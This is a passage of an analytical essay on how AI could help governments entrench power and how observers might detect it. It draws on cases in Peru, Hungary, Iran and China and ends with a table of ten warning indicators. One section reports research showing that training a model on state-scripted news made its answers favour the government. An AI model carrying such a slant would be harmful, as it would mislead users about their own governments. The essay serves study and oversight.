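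Mass surveillance used to take a lot of labour. Towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) puts this at one watcher for every 60 inhabitants and suggests that a government could use AI to assign a software agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

The comparison is fair for watching people but not for everything a secret police force does. Informants reported private conversations at home and at work, many of which never pass through a computer, and someone had to make the arrests.

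In Iran, AI surveillance was not enough to stop mass protests, and the government still needed thousands of armed people who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that after protests began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

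In China in 2022, by contrast, a few officials may have been able to stop many people remotely. Depositors at rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to protest over frozen savings, and local officials reportedly turned their pandemic health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Stopping them at railway stations would have taken many police officers, any of whom might have asked what the depositors had to do with public health.

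How much labour AI saves therefore depends on what the government wants to do. Once the system exists, a government needs very few people to block a bank account, a permit or a journey. It still needs many people to clear a crowd from a square, at least until machines can replace armed police.

### Would AI revenue work like oil?

Leaders also need people's taxes, so a government that could live on AI revenue might come to resemble an oil state. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites research that countries with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule after trying democracy.

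Oil gives a government money to buy loyalty, and it may also give its owners a reason to oppose democracy. They cannot move an oil field abroad, so they have more reason to support a ruler who keeps voters from taxing it. People who can move their money abroad have less to fear from those voters.

AI fits this comparison only partly. Many oil states own their oil, but income from AI goes first to companies, often foreign ones. A government that taxed these companies heavily would depend less on millions of workers but more on a few firms, which might be able to bargain hard. AI wealth is also easier to move than oil. A data center stays where it is, but its owner can copy a model abroad and build the next data center in another country.

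Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. New revenue is probably more dangerous where courts and legislatures are already weak.

The comparison with oil-rich states may understate the risk in one respect, because capable AI could also replace some of the clerks and soldiers whom an oil-rich ruler still has to pay. But a change in how a state finances itself would take years to show in its budget, so the fiscal argument is more useful for judging long-term danger than for detecting an attempt already under way.

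### The conditions that made democracy useful to rulers

Revenue is only one reason rulers have shared power. Von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies emerged and lasted, and asked which of those causes AI might weaken.

Voting rights spread partly because governments that needed large numbers of men to fight often gave them the vote in return. Most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, although governments might still have to ask taxpayers to pay for the weapons. Groups outside the state could also get cheap drones, which might give rulers a new reason to keep the public content.

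Industrial economies needed educated workers, who could bargain for political rights. AI companies still compete for skilled people, but they need a small number of specialists rather than an educated population. If AI also widens inequality, wealthy people will have more to lose from voters who favour redistribution. Von Knebel notes that the evidence on AI and inequality is mixed, and that some studies find AI narrows gaps within occupations.

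This account explains why a government might eventually find democracy burdensome and unnecessary, but it is less useful for monitoring a particular leader over the next year. Voting rights don't disappear when conscription ends, and people who have them can defend them in court and at elections. The research also rests on a few historical cases in which many things changed at once, as von Knebel acknowledges.

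Democracies have also been better at handling information. The Soviet Union, for example, could not process enough of it to run a planned economy well. Von Knebel thinks this advantage is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government analyse huge amounts of data. Research on AI in authoritarian states gives reasons to doubt that.

### When AI misinforms the ruler

People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the data a government collects about them is misleading. Political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang tested it with 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023).

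The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought, in language that was rare in its training data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes Yang's conclusion that more data does not easily solve the problem. But data from freer countries helps, as Yang and Roberts also argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*.

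This limit probably offers the least protection in a democracy that has only begun to decline. Its citizens have spent years criticizing the government openly, so their old posts would make good training data. Newer posts would become less useful only as people learned to keep quiet.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom really threaten the government, and is right 99 percent of the time. It will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be correct. If an officer spent an hour on each alert, the review would take five or six full-time staff a year. The government can skip the review, but then it will punish thousands of innocent people and may turn them against it.

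The conclusion that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" is true only if perfect means free of errors. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for a small office to check. Some rulers may also not mind punishing innocent people if it frightens everyone else.

More importantly, a leader who wants to entrench a government often knows who is in the way, because judges, opposition politicians and journalists are public figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is much more reliable at identifying a known person than at finding an unknown threat among millions. The rare-events problem is therefore a reason to worry less about mass prediction, but not about the targeting of known opponents.

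AI systems can also pass on the distortions of the people around them. Local officials may hide incidents when the central government wants stability, or exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, and vendors have reason to overstate how well their products work. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that AI might let a government rely less on human agents with their own motives. She has also found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, makes some errors or refuses to answer when analysing Chinese legal documents. A ministry that used a censored model to learn about its own country could get similar errors and refusals.

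Bad information could make a leader either less or more dangerous. It might keep a government from noticing real opposition until that opposition was too strong to suppress. But it might also convince a leader that the public would accept a self-coup, and the attempt could do great harm even if it failed.

### What to count

An observer can start with particular coercive acts, such as arresting a politician, freezing an organization's bank account or removing people from the electoral roll. For each one, the observer can count how many people must act before it can happen, and how many of them know enough to object. Comparing these counts with those from a few years earlier shows whether the government now needs less cooperation.

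A count based on job titles can overstate how many people could block a power grab. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day is unlikely to examine any of them closely, and staff who maintain the computers may not know what the system is for. A better test is whether anyone in the chain has recently stopped an action, and whether it went ahead later anyway. Having fewer participants also weakens a separate check, because fewer people could tell a journalist.

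A low number is not suspicious in itself. A tax office may need one person to send a routine fine that once took five, and most citizens will be glad of it. A reduction is more worrying if it affects powers a leader could use against opponents and nobody outside the leader's control has to approve their use.

The count should also include suppliers, because a leader who uses AI depends on new people. Someone has to provide the models and computing power, maintain the software and supply current data. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company or flaw can compromise all of them.

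How well several suppliers restrain a leader depends on whether a task needs all of them or only one. Suppose each of three suppliers would refuse an unlawful request 70 percent of the time, independently. If the task needs all three, it goes ahead less than 3 percent of the time. If any one of them can do it alone, it goes ahead about 66 percent of the time, because the government can use whichever supplier agrees. Three companies that resell the same underlying model may count as only one supplier.

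A supplier must also be able to refuse in practice. Beraja and colleagues' data include 1,095 Chinese facial-recognition firms with at least one security contract, but even China's most successful entrepreneurs lack reliable legal protection against the state. In a freer country, an observer can check whether the contract lets the company suspend a service that the government uses unlawfully. It also matters whether the company runs the system itself, because a supplier that has handed over a working copy may have nothing left to withhold.

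## Ask whether abuses would still come to light in time

A contract that lets a supplier suspend a service helps only if somebody finds out how the government is using the service. Usually an insider first notices an abuse and tells a reporter, a lawmaker or an inspector. The press or a watchdog then publishes it, and a court or legislature acts. If one step fails, the later ones may never happen, and a remedy helps much less if it comes after the leader has replaced the judges.

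AI could interfere at each step of exposing an abuse. An official who reads an AI summary of a case file may never see the complaint that would have raised suspicion. Replacing clerks with software removes people who might have called a reporter, and monitoring staff messages could deter the clerks who remain. A government that controls the main news outlets can limit coverage of a story, and chatbots may repeat those outlets' version of it. Courts and legislatures may learn of an action only after it is complete.

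### Fewer people who could tell

Many US scandals became public because employees or officers spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, among others. They argue that a government's AI systems will not blow the whistle by default, because developers will have to build them to protect government secrets. Officials who understand this may hand their most controversial work to AI.

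The same calculation applies to leaks as to refusals. If each of 100 insiders independently has a 1 percent chance of disclosing an abuse, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With ten insiders, it is about 10 percent.

An observer also needs to know how soon the disclosure would come. The table treats the 1 percent as each insider's chance of disclosing the abuse in a single year.

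| Insiders | Disclosure within one year | Disclosure within two years | Time until disclosure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 87% | About 8 months |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | About 7 years |

Bukele's party took two years to replace El Salvador's constitutional judges. On these figures, that would probably be long enough for an abuse known to 100 people to come out, but not one known to ten.

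AI could greatly reduce the number of insiders who might disclose an abuse. In Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people now do work that once took 2,000, according to Rozenshtein. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing an abuse, the chance that at least one of them would do so would fall from 86 percent to 2 percent. The real loss is probably smaller, because most of the 2,000 analysts would have seen too little to recognize an abuse. The people who remain may also see more than their predecessors did. For example, one administrator with access to a system's logs might be able to prove an abuse that would once have required many witnesses.

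### What Peru's intelligence chief paid

An insider also needs someone to publish the story. The best evidence of how much a government will pay to prevent publication comes from Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Fujimori in the 1990s. Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He kept receipts and signed contracts, and he videotaped many of the meetings, partly so he could threaten anyone who turned against him.

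In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with testimony and press reports, to compare the prices. Their data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

| Whom Montesinos bribed | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess |
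| Owners of the three highest-paid television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all television |

McMillan and Zoido treated the price of each bribe as a measure of how much Montesinos feared the person he was paying. They inferred from television's high price that it was the strongest check on the government.

Montesinos could choose which politicians and judges to bribe, but he had to buy every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could broadcast a damaging story by itself. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. He did not need the other 52. On the Supreme Court, three of the five judges were enough.

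The other reason was that millions of people learned of an abuse from television, and each knew that the others had heard too. A broadcast could therefore set off protests in a way that a judge's private knowledge could not.

The argument about choice also weakens the inference. The size of a bribe depends on the recipient's bargaining power as well as on the harm they could do. A judge may accept a small bribe because the government could bribe other judges instead, even if an honest court would have stopped it. The courts had also lost much of their independence before these records begin. By 1997, the government had moved 73 percent of the judiciary into provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. In a country whose courts still work, a leader might have to pay judges far more, or might find none who would take a bribe. Television owners were also richer than judges, although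 McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap in bribes, because the channels were deep in debt.

The ledger also lists no price for people who refused bribes. Baruch Ivcher, who owned the second-largest television channel, said he turned down $19 million. The government then stripped him of his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. The ledger omits the armed forces too, because Montesinos controlled them mainly through promotions.

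The government fell because of an outlet that Montesinos had not bought. His bookkeeper took a videotape from him that showed him paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides, and two other congressmen made it public on 14 September 2000. Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, played it over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets so that others could watch, and the bribed channels soon broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. One small independent outlet may therefore matter more than its audience size suggests, provided it has proof and people can pass the story on.

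Peru also shows why the leak arithmetic should not be taken too literally. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people. If each had had a 1 percent chance of exposing him, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about one in ten million. Newspapers published accusations, but the decisive proof stayed hidden for years because most of the people who had it were accomplices. The estimate should therefore include only insiders who have evidence and some reason to reveal it.

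Exposure does not always bring a government down. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited them out. McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak, after two years of poor economic growth and a blatantly rigged election. They also think it mattered that Peruvians could see the bribe being paid, since Montesinos had managed to cast doubt on earlier accusations in print. Video may be less persuasive today, because a government can dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake.

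### Paying for silence with advertising

Observers can often track where state-owned companies advertise, even though few governments leave a record of their bribes. Szeidl and Szucs (2017) did this for Hungary in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, comparing the advertising of state-owned firms with that of private firms, which also wanted to reach readers but had less reason to reward an outlet for its politics.

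In 2011 a business partner of Lajos Simicska, Viktor Orbán's former roommate, bought the free newspaper Metropol. Within a month, state-owned firms raised Metropol's share of their print advertising from 20 to 50 percent. Private firms did not follow. In February 2015 Simicska publicly fell out with Orbán, and state-owned firms cut the share they gave to his group's two dailies from 60 to 20 percent.

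Szeidl and Szucs then measured how often each outlet wrote about corruption scandals. After the quarrel, the share of such articles in Simicska's main daily, Magyar Nemzet, rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to another right-wing paper. After a firm linked to one of Orbán's allies bought Origo, a leading news site, in 2016, the site's share of scandal articles fell by 1.65 points relative to its main rival, while its share of state-owned firms' advertising rose steeply. These changes are large, because articles about scandals made up only about 1.3 percent of the total in the right-wing comparison paper.

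The results are convincing because advertising and coverage moved together in both directions. They do rest on the assumption that a change in an outlet's political connections did not itself change what its readers wanted. Szeidl and Szucs admit that this is less certain for the quarrel, which was very public. In the Econometrica version, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) found that owners' political views mattered as well as the money. The evidence from other countries is weaker. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011), Di Tella and Franceschelli found that Argentine newspapers gave less of their front pages to government scandals when they received more government advertising. But scandals might also sell papers and attract private advertisers, leaving less room for the government's advertisements.

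The Hungarian data also contain an early sign. Origo changed editors before the site was sold. After the editorial change, its corruption coverage fell by half a point, and its share of state-owned firms' advertising rose by about 20 points. Someone watching only for changes of ownership would have missed this.

### When chatbots repeat the official version

None of this required AI. But people who distrust a captured newspaper may ask a chatbot instead, and its answer may draw on the same newspaper.

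In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same political questions in English and in the local languages of 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers studied China to look for a cause. In a large public set of training data, they found long passages from state-coordinated media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the figure ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. They then trained an open model further on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese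 were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the experiment matches that training.

Chatbots may also direct readers to fewer outlets. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026), AI systems' citations of news sites were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as the sites' web traffic. The systems also favoured a country's state-controlled outlets when users asked in that country's language. If readers come to rely on these answers, a government might need to capture fewer outlets to influence what most people hear. Carragher measured citations, however, and leaves their effect on traffic to later research.

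A chatbot can also give someone in a country with a captured press a summary of foreign reporting that no local channel would broadcast. An observer can test whether chatbots pass on such reporting or leave it out by asking several of them about a recent scandal, in the local language and in English, and comparing the answers.

### Too fast, untraceable or secret

Once an abuse is public, courts and legislatures still have to remedy it, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe several ways AI could leave them unable to act.

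The first problem is that AI systems might carry out an illegal action before a judge can hear the case. Someone who learns of the government's plan in advance can ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop. Once the action is complete, the victims can only sue for compensation, which is hard to win from the US federal government and may be inadequate. This matters most when nobody can undo the harm. A bank can unfreeze an opposition party's account after a week, but if the election took place during that week, the party can't recover the campaigning it missed. Courts can do more about a program that continues, because they can still forbid its further use.

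It may also be hard to prove who acted. People can usually check whether someone is a federal officer, although US immigration agents have recently worn masks. An AI agent that acts online may carry no sign of who runs it. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a hack against a rival politician. If the victim cannot trace the hack to an agency, the victim has nobody to sue, and the government can blame criminals or a foreign state. The agency's logs might contain the proof, but the agency controls them.

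Secrecy makes both problems worse. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box", meaning opaque AI inside secret programs (Patel 2025, reviewing Deeks's book). Rozenshtein adds that Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee such systems, and that the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

An AI system that is both opaque and secret is harder to oversee than one that is only opaque or only secret. Auditors can test a system they do not understand by giving it similar cases and comparing the results, and an inspector with a security clearance can read a classified file. But testing a classified AI system requires a clearance, technical skill and access to the system itself. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI with the necessary experts and clearances, but warns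 that the agencies might capture that office too.

These dangers are still mostly predictions. O'Keefe and colleagues do not cite a case in which an AI system finished an unlawful action before a judge could stop it, and Rozenshtein's example, a cyberattack that US systems launch and complete within minutes, is hypothetical. Governments could already act quickly and secretly before AI, but AI would let more agencies do so routinely.

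### Does a quiet record mean fewer failures?

If governments become better at keeping problems out of sight, those with the most advanced administrations might have the fewest problems on public record. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, looked for this pattern in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. For each country and year, Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, listed any incident. Niu then compared this with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online government services.

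Countries became less likely to have a recorded incident as their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu presents this as a finding about state capacity and digitalization in general, but the estimate uses only this index of online services.

The evidence is thin. The main estimate, from 80 observations that each covered one country in one year, missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a significant result but could include only six countries, because the other four had incidents either in every year or in none.

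Niu attributes this pattern to digital administrations handling errors and complaints internally, so that fewer become public disputes. But the pattern would also appear if these governments made fewer mistakes, which Niu accepts the data cannot rule out. Niu also found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per inhabitant, and takes this as a sign that digital governments have fewer public disputes without being safer. That estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Niu says it covers only years with a recorded incident, yet the results table lists 80 observations for it, the same number as for the main estimate.

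News coverage is another possible explanation. The database relies on public reports, and in a supplementary analysis larger countries were more likely to have a recorded incident, perhaps because they have more journalists. The main method controls for constant differences between countries, but not for a press that shrinks or loses interest while online services improve.

Niu also describes two scandals that took a long time to surface in highly digitized states. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove they did not owe the money. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards caused systematic errors in childcare benefits. These cases show that serious harm can build up while little is publicly reported. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because we only know about the cases that came out.

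The safety and concealment explanations are both plausible, and the study is too small to show which is right. For a particular ministry, complaints and appeals may help distinguish them. If its systems are improving, complaints and successful appeals should fall along with news reports. If people keep winning appeals while news reports decline, the ministry is probably hiding its failures or the press has stopped looking. Most recorded AI incidents are accidents, and a government would try harder to conceal a deliberate abuse than an accident.

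### AI for reporters, auditors and courts

AI could also make abuses easier to find. Szeidl and Szucs had to choose keywords for each scandal and check a sample of articles by hand. A language model could now do much of that work for every outlet in a country, every week. A reporter with a million leaked pages can search them in days, and a small audit office can compare all the contracts a ministry signs instead of just a sample of them.

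O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could do more to expose abuses. A government system might automatically alert Congress to an abuse or comply with a subpoena. Other tools might give whistleblowers an untraceable way to report, or might audit a secret system without revealing sensitive information. These are still research questions. A system that sends automatic alerts would also need protection from the government it reports on.

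Niu's more modest suggestion is that software that assembles a case file or a briefing should record which documents it found but left out, and why. An auditor could then check whether a benefits system regularly dropped evidence that favoured claimants. The record would also help the officials who use the system, since they cannot report an abuse if the software has removed every trace of it from their files.

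Automation may even leave more evidence than the old methods did. Officials can give a sensitive order in person and leave no record, but an AI system needs instructions, and its operator can store them along with every draft and decision. Montesinos kept his tapes for protection, but one of them led to his downfall. A ministry's logs could be just as dangerous to a leader if an administrator copied them or a court obtained them.

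AI logs can help expose abuses only if they are kept and people outside the government can get them. AI does not help a reporter read a contract that the government has classified, but the government can use it to search its staff's messages for the reporter's source. AI is therefore most likely to help expose abuses where the law already makes agencies keep records and hand them over. If a government starts deleting its AI logs sooner, or exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, it removes that advantage before anyone has an abuse to report.

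## Choose the indicators and find the data

Before any scandal breaks, an observer can record that an agency has started deleting its AI logs sooner. Intelligence agencies have kept lists of such warning signs since the early Cold War, when they looked for signs of missile launches and troop deployments. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the same method to the danger that people lose control of AI systems. It distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. For example, "an agency deletes its AI logs sooner" is an indicator, and a published schedule that shows the tax office doing so is an indication.

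It helps to write the list of indicators in advance, because people get used to slow change. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends preset indicators because an analyst who works on one subject for a long time may miss the significance of small changes. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, which summarizes a technique from the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, advises making a separate list for each competing explanation.

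When a government automates quickly, the two main explanations are that it is entrenching itself or that it is just modernizing. A government that is just modernizing would probably start with the offices that have the longest backlogs and leave its auditors in place, while one that is entrenching itself has more reason to start with offices that have refused orders. The order in which offices were automated is a useful indicator because observers can agree on it even if they disagree about the leader.

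### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator, such as a signed contract for an AI system that is not yet in use, appears early enough for someone to act on it.

The indicator should also be specific to AI. Dismissing judges is a serious sign of democratic backsliding, but it doesn't show whether a government is using AI, so an observer should track it on a separate list.

People outside the government need to be able to see an indicator. An observer who relied on finding secret instructions to a model would usually have nothing to record, even though such an instruction might be the best evidence.

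It should be hard for a government to fake a reassuring result on an indicator. A ministry can easily announce that a human reviews every decision, but the reviewers' workload is harder to hide. If four reviewers handle 4,800 decisions in an eight-hour day, they spend an average of 24 seconds on each.

Finally, before looking at the data, the observer should write down the most likely innocent explanation and what evidence would support it. Otherwise people can accept or reject any explanation afterwards based on whether they support the leader.

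These tests often conflict because early signs tend to be ambiguous. A useful list therefore includes both contract terms, which appear early, and disobedience of court orders, which is much harder to explain away.

### The ten indicators

In the table, a coercive decision means a decision to arrest, detain, deport or fine someone, freeze an account, or take away a permit, a benefit or a vote. Nobody has measured the lead times, so the ones given are rough judgments about how long contracts, staffing changes and court cases take.

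| | Indicator and definition | Where to look | Likely lead time | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Nobody can refuse.** AI makes or triggers coercive decisions, and no named official has the authority and time to stop them | AI inventories, agency manuals, staffing and caseload figures | Months, while former staff can still return | Staff shortages, or a large volume of routine cases |
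| 2 | **Leader above law.** Contracts or system rules put a leader's instructions above the law, or remove the supplier's limits on use | Tenders, contracts, standard clauses, suppliers' policies | One to two years, if the contract comes well before the system | The government does not want a company to veto lawful policy |
| 3 | **Fewer lawyers and watchdogs.** An agency cuts legal and oversight posts faster than other posts as it brings in AI | Budgets, staff statistics, vacancies | About a year | General savings, or a hiring freeze |
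| 4 | **Loyalty screening.** An agency uses AI to judge the political loyalty of staff or applicants, or to find people who talk to the press or watchdogs | Software contracts, privacy notices, unions, lawsuits | Months | Protection against spies and data theft, or faster hiring |
| 5 | **Merged databases.** The executive links records that agencies collected for separate purposes and controls who can search them | Data-sharing agreements, dataset inventories, contracts | One to two years before serious misuse | Fraud detection, or fewer forms for citizens |
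| 6 | **Exemption from scrutiny.** The government removes coercive AI systems from inventories or audits | Changes to rules, and contracts that match no inventory entry | A year or more | Real security needs, or less paperwork for minor tools |
| 7 | **Central control.** One office or supplier controls AI across agencies, and the legislature and courts have clearly weaker models | Spending records, access agreements, budgets of courts and parliament | One to three years | Bulk discounts, better security, slow purchasing by courts |
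| 8 | **Targeted enforcement.** Automated enforcement falls on opponents or journalists more often than on comparable people | Court cases, complaints, enforcement statistics | Weeks to months | Real offences, or chance in a small sample |
| 9 | **Courts ignored or outrun.** An agency disobeys an order about an AI system, or repeatedly acts before a judge can rule | Court dockets, compliance reports | Weeks, or none | Technical difficulty, or an unclear order |
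| 10 | **Direct command.** AI in election administration or the security forces answers to the leader without the usual independent body or chain of command | Election rules, command structures, contracts | Until the next election, or none for armed units | Better voter services, or a lawful military reform |

### Where the list comes from

*From Democracies to Autocracies* is the source of much of the list. It compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and identifies six recurring features. The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, testing and launch to its current state. They used investigative reports, audits, procurement notices, official statements and leaked screenshots, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

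| Recurring feature | Example | Related indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on automation | Israel's Lavender recommended military targets in Gaza, and operators could defer to it | 1 |
| Mass integration and centralization of data | A police platform in Xinjiang combined medical, biometric, location and utility records | 5 |
| Use of administrative and military systems for repression | Moscow authorities used Sfera, a face-payment system for the metro, to identify protesters | 5, 8, 10 |
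| Gaps in oversight and regulation | British police used facial-recognition vans under a patchwork of recommendations | 6 |
| Weak compliance by users | US police gave vague reasons for searching licence-plate data from the company Flock Safety | 1, 6 |
| Harm to protected groups | In tests, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | 8 |

The researchers expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies but found no clear pattern by regime type. That gives democracies a good reason to take the features seriously. It also makes the features harder to use as indicators, because a feature that is as common in stable democracies as in autocracies does not show that entrenchment is under way.

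The sample adds to this difficulty because the researchers chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control and did not compare them with harmless ones. They also left protective features for later work and warn against generalizing from six cases. The ten indicators therefore use narrower versions of the features. Linked databases, for example, count only if the executive controls who can search them.

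Across the six cases, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck was the only system that officials had formally dismantled. The city abandoned it after a series of bias audits, and officials cited test results showing that it did worse than the existing process. When a government acts on a flaw found by an independent test, that is evidence against entrenchment.

The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift*, from a group of former US national security officials, covers the political conditions around the software. Its six categories are weaker checks and balances, pressure on the press and civil society, electoral manipulation, politicized security forces, the use of law to legitimize repression, and state control of education. The signs it lists in these categories include the transfer of functions from independent agencies to the executive, promotions based on political allegiance, and arrests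 of dissidents on vague security grounds. These signs support the indicators on oversight posts, targeted enforcement and direct command.

The Steady State stresses that its indicators do not predict anything in isolation, and recommends watching how quickly they accumulate and whether they reverse earlier democratic gains. It does not mention AI or give figures on how well the list would have worked in past cases.

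The indicators on supplier limits, central control and the courts rest more on legal argument than on cases. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a gap between the AI available to the executive and the AI available to everyone else, and they ask which tools could help the courts close it. They also list attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse among the current strains on the US system. Nobody has tested any of the ten indicators against a series of governments whose outcomes are known.

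### Tell a warning from ordinary modernization

Which decisions the government automates and who can still stop them matter more than how quickly it adopts AI. Rapid adoption is not a warning sign in itself. The Trump and Biden administrations both promoted it, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the AI loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The remark is relevant to the loss of people who can refuse, but it also offers an innocent explanation. An official who complains in public about a shortage of reviewers is probably not part of a plan to remove them. The shortage could still help a later leader concentrate power, so an observer should find out which decisions lost their reviewers.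 Losing the people who check decisions to cut off benefits matters much more than losing those who check crop forecasts.

Naming a reviewer gives little reassurance if that person doesn't have enough time to think. The Israeli military said that analysts checked whether Lavender's targets met the criteria in international law and its own directives. Investigative reports cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that each target was male. At that pace, one analyst could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift.

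Contract language can be just as ambiguous. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many US agencies, made a new AI clause mandatory from 19 October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that after two rounds of public comment, GSA cut most of the clause's references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a 2025 executive order. But the government kept the right to test language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase was unclear and feared that officials could use it to reject suppliers.

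The clause also requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought this left officials a little room to coerce a supplier, though less than the earlier drafts had. None of the terms Will reports puts the president's instructions above the law, so the clause is not a clear case of the indicator. It would be more worrying if an agency used it to drop a supplier whose model gave accurate but unwelcome answers. The changes between drafts are mildly reassuring because they suggest outside critics could still influence the rules.

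Staff monitoring is harder to judge because agencies rarely announce what their software looks for. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* cites a Reuters report that Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers of a plan to use AI to look for messages hostile to Donald Trump or Elon Musk. The agency called the report "categorically false". A contract or a list of search terms could settle the question by showing whether the software looks for criticism of the president or for something with an ordinary security purpose, such as large downloads of secret files.

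Hiring tools raise a similar problem. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not belong in the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office probably wants to speed up hiring. But if an agency later added political criteria to such a tool, outsiders might have fewer risk documents that could reveal the change.

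A database's original purpose is also a poor guide to its later use. Moscow introduced Sfera to make metro payments easier, and the system drew on records from public services, local administration and passport databases. As of 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when they had not protested again. An observer should therefore record who may search a merged database and whether the law forbids new uses, and give little weight to the purpose announced at its launch.

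To detect targeted enforcement, an observer needs a comparison group. Suppose a tax agency's software selects 2 percent of businesses for audit. Among 100 opposition donors whose businesses are similar to the rest, about two should be audited. If eight are, the probability of seeing that many or more by chance is about one in a thousand. The similarity matters because software may lawfully select larger or more complicated businesses more often. Anyone who checks 1,000 such groups should expect about one result like this even if the agency treats everyone fairly.

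It is easier to document who has access to the best models than whom the software targets. An observer can compare the AI systems, budgets and computing power available to the executive, the legislature and the courts. A court that lags by a year may be slow to buy software. It is more worrying if the executive blocks the court's purchase or arranges exclusive access for itself.

How a government responds to a court order is often more informative than how long it takes to comply. It is normal for an agency to tell the judge it needs three more weeks to change its software, but not to keep using the software without telling the court. If an agency acts before a judge can rule, the observer should check whether it has done so before and whether the matter was really urgent.

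*AI and democracy* describes how AI could support efforts to expand voter registration and turnout. Whether its use in elections is a warning sign therefore depends on who controls the system. Software that an independent electoral commission runs and tests in public is much less worrying than the same software run by the leader's office.

### What AI use inventories show

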